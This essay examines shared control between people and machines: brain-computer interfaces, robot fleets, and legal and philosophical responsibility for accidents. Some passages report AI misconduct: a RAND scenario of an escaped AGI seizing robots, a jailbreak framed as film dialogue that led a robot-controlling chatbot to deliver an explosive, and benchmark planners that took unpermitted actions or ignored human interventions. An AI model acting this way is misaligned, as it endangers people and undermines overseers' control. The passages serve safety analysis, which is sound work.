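In a simpler version of the arm task, each participant had to move one block per attempt. The supplement to the study gives these success counts:

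| | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Other three participants, combined | 25 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

Ten successes in 32 attempts is a much lower rate than the 93% that the review reports for him in the four-block task. The rules probably explain part of the difference. In the simpler task, an attempt ended when he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. In the four-block task, he could go back and correct a misplaced block. He did that task seven times, so 93% would fit 26 correctly placed blocks out of 28.

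The person and the copilot also divided the work unevenly. The participant steered the arm across the table, and once it came within 2.54 cm of a block's centre, the arm picked up the block automatically. In effect, α dropped to zero for the grasp. This helps someone whose signal is too noisy for fine movements, but the arm may also pick up the wrong object if it passes over one. The arm did pick up a wrong block in an early trial that used a different rule for choosing the target. Such a mistake hardly matters with blocks 12 to 14 cm apart, but it could matter a great deal with two bottles of pills on a bedside table.

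Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer who wasn't involved in the study, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that it was preliminary, with one patient and tasks unlike those of daily life. Lee and colleagues had also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but didn't continue with them because their EEG signals changed too little when they attempted leg movements. Fernández said that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That is true of the choice of block when the copilot guesses correctly, but the user has no control over the grasp itself.

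*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction by reading a goal from the brain once and leaving the whole movement to a learned model. The researchers combined recordings from monkeys' brains with a simulated robot that had to grasp one of three cubes. Nothing in the scene indicated which one was the target. The best version grasped the right cube in 81% of 132 new scenes, and when the researchers swapped in a brain signal for a different goal, the robot's behaviour changed accordingly.

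Li and colleagues acknowledge that an error in reading the goal carries through the entire task. The robot updates its movements about twice a second, but it keeps the original goal for the whole attempt, which can last about 23 seconds. Unless the design also had a stop command, a user who changed her mind would have to wait for the attempt to end. The system could even read a goal from activity before the monkey had received the signal to move. People sometimes prepare a movement and then decide against it, so a robot that acts on preparation could carry out a movement its user has just rejected.

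A brain-controlled vehicle can have a separate stop command. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person with paralysed arms and legs used a brain implant to drive a real vehicle remotely on a closed test site. The participant controlled speed and steering by moving a cursor. For driving in a simulated town with traffic, the final system added an imagined click that braked to a full stop. The click depends on the same implant, so it wouldn't work if the implant failed. The vehicle would then need to detect the loss of signal and stop by itself, like a robot that has lost its network connection.

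Some designers want to extend such interfaces to people who find it hard to plan or check an action. Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024), in *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, describe a system in which the user supplies a general intention and an AI works out the details. They hope it will help people with cognitive impairments, whom conventional interfaces often exclude. These users stand to gain the most from the AI but may also be the least able to notice when it has misunderstood them. Someone else, such as a trusted carer, would sometimes have to supervise the AI for them.

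### Implants and limbs that adjust themselves

Some devices act without waiting for a command. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an adaptive brain stimulator from Medtronic for Parkinson's disease. It measures brain activity linked to the symptoms and adjusts its own current within limits that a clinician has set. The patient gives no instruction from moment to moment, so there is no h to blend. Supervision falls to three parties, none of whom knows enough alone:

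| | Knows | Can change | Usually can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | How the device affects daily life | Programs that the clinician has made available | Inspect or alter the software |
| Clinician | The patient's condition and medical history | Settings and limits | Watch the device between appointments |
| Manufacturer | The software, and faults reported by all users | The software itself and the supply of parts | See what a setting does to one person's life |

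The patient's reports are essential, but the device can affect her judgement. Brain stimulation occasionally makes people impulsive or changes their mood, and a patient may feel very well on a setting whose effects alarm her family. It would be sensible for her to name someone in advance who can ask the clinician for a review. That person shouldn't be able to change the settings, because the device acts on the patient's brain.

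Cutting power to a powered leg or an exoskeleton can make the wearer fall, just as it can make a humanoid fall. The manufacturer therefore has to build in a stop that locks the joints or lowers the wearer slowly.

Updates complicate this because a wearer learns how her device responds and plans her movements accordingly. If an update makes a powered knee bend slightly earlier, she could fall on stairs she has climbed for years. She should be able to choose when to install such a change, try it somewhere safe and return to the old version. But delaying a security fix could leave an implant open to attack, so manufacturers should, wherever they can, keep security fixes separate from updates that change how a device responds.

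Some software also changes without an update. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) describes a brain implant with an AI decoder that adjusts to small shifts in the brain as the user practises an imagined movement. This adaptation is useful because earlier devices of this kind worked for only a day or two. But the decoder may behave differently a few months after a clinician checks it, so an investigator would need a dated copy to find out how it behaved on the day of an accident.

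The worst problem for a wearer may be that the manufacturer disappears. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight. The company stopped making it in 2019 and almost went out of business in 2020, which left users without dependable repairs or support. They could keep an ageing device in their eye or have surgery to remove it. Users of external devices can lose support too. In 2024 the exoskeleton maker Lifeward at first refused to repair a paralysed man's device because it was more than five years old, although the fault was minor. The company agreed to the repair after the case drew publicity.

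In these cases the party with the technical knowledge had withdrawn, and the patient and clinician couldn't take over its role. Regulators could require implant makers to deposit their software, tools and documentation with a third party, which would release them if support ended. They could also require makers to set aside money for repairs or removal. These requirements would raise costs, which would burden small companies most. They still seem justified for an implant, because the patient can't simply switch to a competitor.

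### When an AI gives a person instructions

The roles can also reverse, with software choosing the goal and a person carrying out the movement. Warehouse workers already collect goods on instructions from a headset. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users, can also hire people. In February 2026 the website RentAHuman began letting them hire people, in roughly the role of a robot, for errands such as picking up a parcel or taking photographs.

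A person hired by an AI agent to run an errand controls her every movement, so her share of control in the formula would be 1. That overstates her control, because she may not know what the errand is for. Suppose an agent hires one person to photograph a building's entrances, another to ask when the guards change and a third to deliver a heavy box. Each task looks harmless. Only the agent's user and the platform could see how the tasks fit together, and the user may have given the agent a broad goal without reading the individual instructions.

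The agent's user should be responsible for the instructions, since she set the goal and can stop the agent. The platform can more easily spot suspicious combinations of tasks, at least when one agent orders them all through the same site. It should also verify who is behind each agent and give workers a person to contact. The worker is the last safeguard and needs to know the purpose of a task before she accepts it.

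She can normally refuse, but that means little if refusing lowers her rating or costs her the day's income. Psychological experiments suggest that pressure also weakens people's sense of responsibility. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, both the people who acted on coercive orders and those who gave them felt less agency than people who chose freely. In another experiment, people felt more agency when they had more options. A platform that wants its workers to object to dangerous instructions should therefore let them decline without penalty and pay them for the time already spent.

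The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, covers part of this. Platforms must have people oversee their automated systems, and a human must make any decision to suspend a worker's account. But the directive is mainly about the platform's own software, and it is less clear how far it applies when a customer's AI agent gives the instructions.

### What the rules cover

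Medical-device law in the United States and the EU is the strictest of the three kinds of rules that apply to devices people wear or have implanted. Manufacturers must show that a device is acceptably safe before they sell it, and must report serious problems afterwards. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will add its oversight rules for high-risk devices. Those rules place duties on hospitals but not on patients at home.

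UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation covers consumer products too, such as headsets marketed as measuring concentration. In it, UNESCO calls for explicit consent and the protection of mental privacy, advises against non-medical use in children and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity.

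Chile has gone further by protecting *neurorights*, legal rights over one's own brain and mind. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment and bought one of the company's headsets.

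| | Main strength | Main gap for shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Medical-device law | Binding checks before and after sale | Does little for patients whose manufacturer closes; leaves out many consumer headsets |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Covers medical, workplace and consumer uses | Not binding |
| Chile's constitution | A court can enforce it against a company | Protects the brain and its data, but doesn't divide control between user and machine |

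None of them gives a user the right to know or change α, her share of control. Medical-device regulators could add this right most easily, because they already examine a device's settings and instructions. They could require the manufacturer to disclose who sets α, show the user when it changes and get her consent before an update lowers it. A fixed minimum for α would be a mistake, since someone with a very weak signal may do more with an α of 0.2 than with one of 0.8.

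### Safety records and private thoughts

Outside supervisors of a human-machine hybrid need data from the person's body. Recording everything a warehouse robot's software detected and did is mostly a technical matter, but a complete recording from an implant may include what its user tried to do, and even things she decided against.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with the motor neurone disease ALS who used a brain implant at home, without researchers present, for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. The implant decoded his attempts to speak, and he used it to communicate almost two million words to his family, friends and colleagues. A full log of what he said would contain most of his private conversations.

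To tell whether the user or the machine caused an accident with a robot arm, an investigator would usually need only the command decoded from the user's brain signals, the machine's command, how much each contributed, and the resulting movement. The device could store these for a few days under the user's control and preserve them only after a fall or a collision. Raw brain signals would stay out of the log unless the user agreed. Without them, though, nobody could tell whether the decoder misread her or she intended the movement, so she might have to choose between her privacy and the evidence that would clear her.

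Letting an outsider intervene is harder to justify than letting one investigate afterwards. A stranger may reasonably press the stop button on a delivery robot, but a manufacturer that could freeze someone's powered leg from a distance would have power over that person's body, and a hacker might gain the same power. Other people have a right not to be hit by a strong powered arm, but force and speed limits built into the device can protect them without anyone watching. A remote stop is easier to justify for an arm mounted on a table than for one attached to a person. Stopping a brain implant remotely should require the patient's advance consent and a clinician's involvement.

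## Who should supervise a model that drives many robots?

A powered leg has one wearer, but the model that controls the robot in the care home may also control thousands of others. A supervisor at the home sees only that robot. If an update to the model makes the robot turn more sharply, every other robot that runs the model may do the same by the next morning.

Suppose 5,000 care robots each support residents on 20 walks a day, and an update causes one extra fall in every 10,000 walks. That is about ten extra falls a day across the fleet's 100,000 walks. But a home with one robot would see such a fall only about once in 500 days, and its nurses would probably blame bad luck. Somebody has to compare reports from the whole fleet to notice the pattern.

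Sharing a model also makes repairs easier. A nurse who learns from an accident can warn her colleagues, whereas a developer can correct every robot at once. The shared model can spread a mistake as widely as a repair, so it matters a great deal who controls it.

### New abilities for old robots

An update could also give robots abilities that nobody considered when the robots went on sale. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. Their worst cases assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The researchers note that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive.

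Vermeer and colleagues describe a scenario in which a hostile state, or an AGI that has escaped human control, takes over many robots through a weakness they share. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads so that emergency services can't get through. They don't estimate how likely this is, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

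Several suggested precautions would also help against ordinary faults. Robots would accept updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. A person would have to authorise any new controller that an AGI wrote or downloaded. Authorised people could take over or shut down a robot through an encrypted link. Each robot would have only the strength, sensors and computing power that its job requires.

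Some of these precautions assume that the intelligence sits inside the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a large model in the cloud uses the robot as a tool. The robot sends its sensor data to the model and receives commands in return. It needs at most one update to give the model access to its sensors and motors, and later improvements happen in the data centre. A rule about wired charging stations would cover that update but not the later improvements. Limiting the robot's own computing power wouldn't help much. Cutting the connection would end the model's control, but the robot would then need to be able to stop safely by itself.

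### What happened when chatbots operated robots

The American company Anthropic has tested how well its Claude models, which it didn't design for robotics, can work with robots. For *Project Fetch* (2025), it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with a handheld controller and then with its own software. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

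With only two teams, the experiment can't give a precise estimate of Claude's effect. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. But one incident showed the value of human supervision. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

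For the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, work alone. A researcher only connected the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. In August 2025, an earlier Claude model working alone had got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

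These tasks mostly involved writing software to read the sensors, send movement commands and detect the ball. Opus 4.7 still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models becoming more capable in general, without a concerted effort to improve their robotics. A developer can therefore release a model with robotic skills the developer didn't plan, and would have to test the model to find them.

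Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave models from several companies a wider range of bodies and controls:

| What the model did | Result |
|---|---|
| Tried to make a collapsed humanoid stand up, in simulation | No model succeeded |
| Moved a robot arm step by step in a simulated kitchen | Models completed 0% to 5.5% of tasks |
| Did the same with a cursor that reports objects and distances | The success rate of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks |
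| Steered a real four-legged robot that could already walk | Some models found a marked table, but none completed a loop of the office corridors |

In the simulations, the researchers paused time while the models worked out each movement. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one. On the real robot, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. A Claude model walked the robot into a rubbish bin and dragged the bin a couple of metres.

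*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) found that people outperformed language models at directing a robot through office delivery tasks. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a study in which none of twelve leading models, given one attempt, could write robot programs as reliable as those written by people. More attempts and better supporting software narrowed the gap. Isola thinks the newest models are starting to overcome these limits, though he expects dedicated robot software to perform better for now.

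In the cursor result, a small tool raised success about fivefold without any change to the model, so a developer that tests only the model could badly underestimate what it can do in a robot. Somebody has to approve the combination of model, tools and body, and check it again when any of them changes.

### The developer, the fleet operator and the site

Usually only the developer can repair the model, but it may never learn of an accident unless somebody reports it. The developer also has a commercial reason to release updates quickly.

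A fleet operator, the company that runs the robots across many sites, can compare robots between sites. It could notice, for example, that falls have doubled in the homes that received an update. It can then hold back the next update or pause a task, though it usually can't correct the model. The people at a single site can stop their own robot, but they see too few accidents to find a rare fault.

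It therefore makes sense for the developer to test each update and describe what it changes, for the operator to decide when robots receive it, and for the site to be able to refuse it for tasks such as supporting residents. Robotaxi companies often develop the software and run the fleet themselves. The same managers then decide whether an update is ready and whether to delay it, so an outside body needs access to the fleet's data.

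The three need tools that work on more than one robot:

| Tool | What it does | Who should hold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged update | Sends the new version to a few robots first | Fleet operator | A small group may not reveal a rare fault |
| Version lock | Keeps the version that the site has accepted | Site or fleet operator | Can delay a security fix; needs the developer to keep old versions running |
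| Rollback | Restores the previous version | Fleet operator, with the developer's support | The old version may have faults too |
| Fleet-wide stop | Brings every robot to a safe state | Fleet operator | A mistake or a hacker could stop the whole fleet |
| Recall order | Forces the company to repair or withdraw a product | Public authority | Usually comes after harm has occurred |

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage but takes time. If the operator sends the faulty update to 1% of the 5,000 care robots, those 50 robots complete 1,000 walks a day and cause one extra fall every ten days on average. The operator would need about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extra fall, so a first week without one is little evidence that the update is safe. With 10% of the fleet, the operator would need about three days.

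Counting near misses, such as stumbles, reveals a harmful update sooner than counting falls. If the update causes 100 extra stumbles for every extra fall, the first 50 robots will cause about ten extra stumbles a day but only about one extra fall every ten days. Residents also stumble for other reasons, so the operator should compare the number of stumbles with the number around similar robots on the old version.

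A fleet-wide stop has to let each robot stop in a way that suits its situation, or it could strand people in traffic, as the Wuhan robotaxi outage did. Someone also needs to check that a recall has fixed the problem, since Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after their recall.

### Does the robot obey after an update?

A supervisor also needs evidence that a robot will stick to its permissions and obey an order to stop. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a way to test this. They measure seven things:

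- whether a robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use;
- whether it responds properly when its sensors or other conditions get worse;
- whether it recovers safely from failures;
- whether its rules still work in a new setting;
- whether it stays within its permissions after an upgrade;
- whether it obeys a person who intervenes;
- whether it keeps a complete record.

In one example, a robot has to put a mug on a table but can't find the mug. It needs a supervisor's approval to open a cupboard containing fragile items. A robot that opens the cupboard without approval and finds the mug fails this test, though it would pass an ordinary test of task success.

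Qin and colleagues ran 125 scenarios in simulated homes with four planning programs. The first picks actions that look feasible, the second picks actions only to finish the task, and the third writes code to combine actions. The fourth is the second program with a log and added checks on permissions, changes in conditions, software versions and recovery.

| | Feasible actions | Task only | Writes code | Added checks |
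|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, all scenarios | 90% | 90% | 88% | 70% |
| Share of actions it had no permission for | 5% | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| Upgrades it detected | 68% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Human interventions it obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Three programs with nearly equal task success differed widely in how well a person could control them. A fourth program, which added checks, had a task success rate 20 percentage points lower, partly because a robot that obeys an order to stop can't finish its task. Even this program adapted its plan successfully after only 32% of upgrades, so detecting a new version is much easier than working out what to do about it.

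The comparison provides little evidence about commercial robots. The researchers wrote the rules used as the correct answers, and the fourth program's checks closely match what the test measures. The first two programs could not detect a human intervention, so they were certain to score zero. The first and third were also simplified imitations of published systems. For the third, the paper's text and tables differ on some results, such as whether it detected 40% or 88% of changes in running conditions.

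The most important limitation for a shared model is that Qin and colleagues designed tests for fleets but didn't run them. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in real use. A fleet operator could still use the method before each update, with its own robots and with rules that an independent safety expert has checked.

### What EU law requires of the model's developer

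The EU's AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the model ends up in a robot. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models and give companies that build on those models up-to-date information about what they can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

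The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which would affect every robot that depends on it. The Digital Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act's direct rules, but it appears to leave the duties on general-purpose models in place.

These duties still leave gaps for robots. The robot's manufacturer should learn about the model's limits, but the Act doesn't require the model's developer to warn the care home before an update, and it doesn't explicitly require a test in each type of robot. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion for general-purpose models, so a specialised model that produces only motor commands may not count as one and may escape these duties altogether.

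### Written rules for robots

A robot can stay within its force limits and still carry out a harmful order. Researchers use the term *semantic safety* for the ability to recognise a harmful instruction or situation from its meaning. For example, a robot would need to recognise that hot water can be poured into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

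One approach is a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that the controlling model receives with its instructions. In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published ASIMOV, a large test of semantic safety built partly from hospital injury reports. They also had software write and amend constitutions. With the best of these, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no constitution. The model still disagreed with people in nearly one case in six, although in some of those it may have been too cautious.

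A model that can read rules can also be persuaded to break them. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes research in which instructions framed as film dialogue persuaded a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. The article recommends combining constitutions with safety checks at several stages and training data about safe and unsafe actions, but it gives no results for the combination.

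In the simulated homes, the planner with added checks took no forbidden actions, which is some support for separate checks. But those checks looked up permissions in a table, which works only for actions that somebody has listed. A care home could use such a table to keep the robot out of the medicine room, though it would still need something closer to judgement when a confused resident asks to go into the garden at night.

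### Can another AI watch the robots?

An AI monitor could provide some of that judgement for a whole fleet. It could read every plan from 5,000 robots, compare their logs and report that robots in 40 homes have begun to turn too sharply. No team of people could do this continuously at a reasonable cost.

The gain in speed is less certain. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a language model took roughly 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each low-level command, and a fall can be over by then. A monitor of this kind could check a plan before the robot starts, but it couldn't catch someone in mid-fall, which remains a job for runtime assurance.

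Berman and colleagues also tested language models as supervisors. A specialised model, MolmoAct, proposed each movement of a simulated robot arm, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. On 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any supervisor. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it too often overrode movements that would have worked.

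On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do alone, the strongest supervisors helped somewhat, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Some older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on these tasks as on the familiar ones, much like a person with automation bias. The tests show that a more capable model isn't automatically a better supervisor, but they are only indirect evidence about a safety monitor because they measured whether the arm finished its task, not whether it avoided hurting anyone.

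The more fundamental risk is that the monitor makes the same mistakes as the model it watches. Suppose the controlling model proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses 10% of dangerous plans. If the two make mistakes independently, one dangerous plan gets through per 10,000 tasks. If half of the dangerous plans come from a blind spot that both models share, the monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest, or 55% in total, and 5.5 get through per 10,000 tasks.

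A monitor from another company should help, though models trained on similar data may still share errors. Giving the monitor different sensors is probably more reliable. A second model given the same camera image might also mistake the reflection in the glass door for the table, but an ultrasonic sensor would detect the glass.

The monitor's powers should be narrow. It could delay a plan, ask a person or trigger the robot's own safe stop, but it shouldn't be able to choose new movements or install updates. AI developers lost control of some of their own software agents in 2026, and a monitor with full control of a fleet could do more damage than any single robot. The fleet operator should also regularly test the monitor with dangerous plans in a simulator, without warning it, and count how many it misses.

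## Who is answerable when supervision fails?

If the nurse, the remote operator and any AI monitor all miss the robot's sharp turn, the resident falls and perhaps breaks a hip. Her family will want to know who is to blame, and somebody has to pay for her treatment. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s that nobody may be to blame for some accidents with learning machines. The resident can still be compensated in such cases, because the law can make a company pay for harm that wasn't its fault.

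### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines and objects. Users can normally predict what a product will do, from the manual or from common knowledge, so they are responsible for how they use it. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

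A machine that goes on learning after delivery doesn't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The parents couldn't have known that it would gallop, and the manufacturer never programmed it to. He argues that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Supervision may not help, because the machine may work too fast for its operator or have better information. Supervision can also defeat the machine's purpose, as when a program meant to diagnose cancer where there are no pathologists needs a pathologist to check every result.

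In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about future weapons. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less they control it. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children. The commander didn't choose the target either, and punishing the aircraft is pointless because it can't suffer.

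Together, the two papers suggest an argument with four premises:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. A learning machine can cause harm that none of its makers or users controlled or foresaw well enough.
3. The machine can't take the blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. If no single person meets the conditions for blame, nobody is to blame.

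It follows that nobody is responsible for some harms. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. That conclusion is hard to apply to civilian life, where people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, as in Matthias's example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm.

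The second premise is also weaker for the care home's robot than for the galloping pet. The robot's sharper turn came from the developer's training, not from learning in the corridor. The developer could have tested the new version with somebody holding the arm, and decided when to release it. Engineers can measure how sharply a robot turns, even though Matthias is right that they can't read a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. A robot that kept learning separately in each home would be closer to his case.

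### Replies to the argument

One reply is that whoever deploys a machine accepts the risk that it will go wrong. On this view, someone did have enough control and foresight to be answerable. The home's manager decides whether the robot walks with residents at all, and she can foresee that some of them will fall, even if not which ones. Similarly, people blame a driver who hits a child while speeding past a school, even if he never saw the child.

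Sparrow accepts this reply for existing weapons because he sees them as similar to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire knows that a shell may land off target. He rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer would then be punished for decisions she didn't make. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't be held fully responsible for what they do.

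No care-home robot is that independent, so the reply works well there if the deployer knew about the risk. If the manager had tested the old version and nobody told her that the new one turned differently, she didn't knowingly accept the risk that led to the resident's injury.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it distributes responsibility among many people. On this view, no single person has to meet all the conditions for blame. In the care home, the developer may have skipped a test, the manager may have allowed automatic updates at night, and the contractor may not have told its operator about them. Each could then deserve part of the blame, although none of them could have foreseen the whole accident. But if they all took reasonable care, none of them deserves blame. Sharing responsibility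 also makes it easy for each of them to blame the others.

A third reply is that blame doesn't always require control. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high rank agrees in advance to answer for everything the autonomous weapons do, in return for the prestige of her office. They admit that this resembles scapegoating but think informed consent makes it fair. They don't endorse the weapons themselves.

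Their proposal would suit the head of a robotics company, who can refuse to release a product, but it would be unfair to a remote operator who has to sign or lose her job. It is also doubtful that anyone can become guilty by agreeing to be guilty. A person can promise to explain an accident, resign over it or pay for it, and that may be all a resident's family needs. Such a promise settles who must answer for the fall, but it doesn't show that the person did anything wrong.

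### Tracking and tracing

It would be better to design the robot and the work around it so that somebody is in control before the accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

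*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and would still do so in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It therefore failed when shown a husky in the snow.

The care home's robot may have had the same kind of flaw before the update. Perhaps it turned gently everywhere, whether or not a frail person was holding its arm. The developer could find out by sending it round the same trolley with and without somebody on its arm. If it turns equally sharply both times, it isn't tracking the reason that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop, so the test should also include a person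 who cries out or tightens her grip.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count. The robot responded to the operator's reason, which was to get past the trolley, but not to the nurse's, which was to keep the resident on her feet. Somebody has to decide which reasons take priority. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose separate lanes for driverless cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, and the home could keep trolleys out of the corridor at night.

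*Tracing* means that the robot's behaviour leads back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for its effects. She needn't be present at the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

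Control can fail even when someone in the chain knows each relevant fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The care home has the same problem if the developer's engineers know about the sharper turn but assume the home will deal with it, while the home's manager feels responsible but doesn't know about the turn.

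Their own definition may not support this conclusion, because it only requires a person to be *in a position to* understand that others may hold her responsible. The developer's engineers could easily have worked out that a family would blame them for a fall, so on a literal reading the robot meets the definition. The stricter reading, that somebody must actually accept the responsibility, is more useful for preventing accidents. The developer could meet it by naming an engineer who must approve any change to how the robot moves while supporting a person, and the home's manager could meet it if she knew what each update changed.

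### The person who takes the blame

Naming somebody as answerable can also backfire, because that person may become a moral crumple zone. The nearest human operator then absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. The nose went so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again.

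American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish also points out that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under this standard, a failed handover can only be the pilot's fault.

Elish allows that operators can make mistakes and that they don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have noticed the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident makes the news at once and somebody was visibly at the controls.

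By appointing a supervisor, a care home can give itself somebody to blame without making its residents safer. If a resident fell and the robot had no supervisor, an inquiry would start with the robot. If it had one, the inquiry would probably start with the log, which would show that she approved the robot's detour a few seconds before the fall. The log may not show that the model had changed that evening or that her screen didn't mention the change. She would be answerable for the result even though she had too little information and no way to stop the turn in time.

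The home and the contractor can reduce this risk by recording what the operator could see and do, as well as what she decided. Her contract should also require her employer to pay any claims, unless she acted recklessly. She would still be at fault if she had approved the detour without looking.

### Who pays?

Perlo and colleagues ask how a patient would collect damages if a highly autonomous robot surgeon removed a healthy organ. Many legal systems already make some people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. Matthias's argument makes collecting damages look harder than it is because he mostly doesn't separate moral responsibility from legal liability.

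The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the people the product is meant for, so a way of turning that is safe in a warehouse robot may be a defect in a robot meant for frail residents.

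The new directive confirms that software is a product, whether it runs inside the robot or in a data centre, so the developer of the controlling model can be liable as well as the firm that built the body. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product first went on sale. It can no longer use this defence if the cause is software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these were within its control. A manufacturer keeps that control after the sale if it can still send updates, directly or through another firm.

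The directive also makes the resident's case easier to prove. If the resident makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the resident shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. It can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

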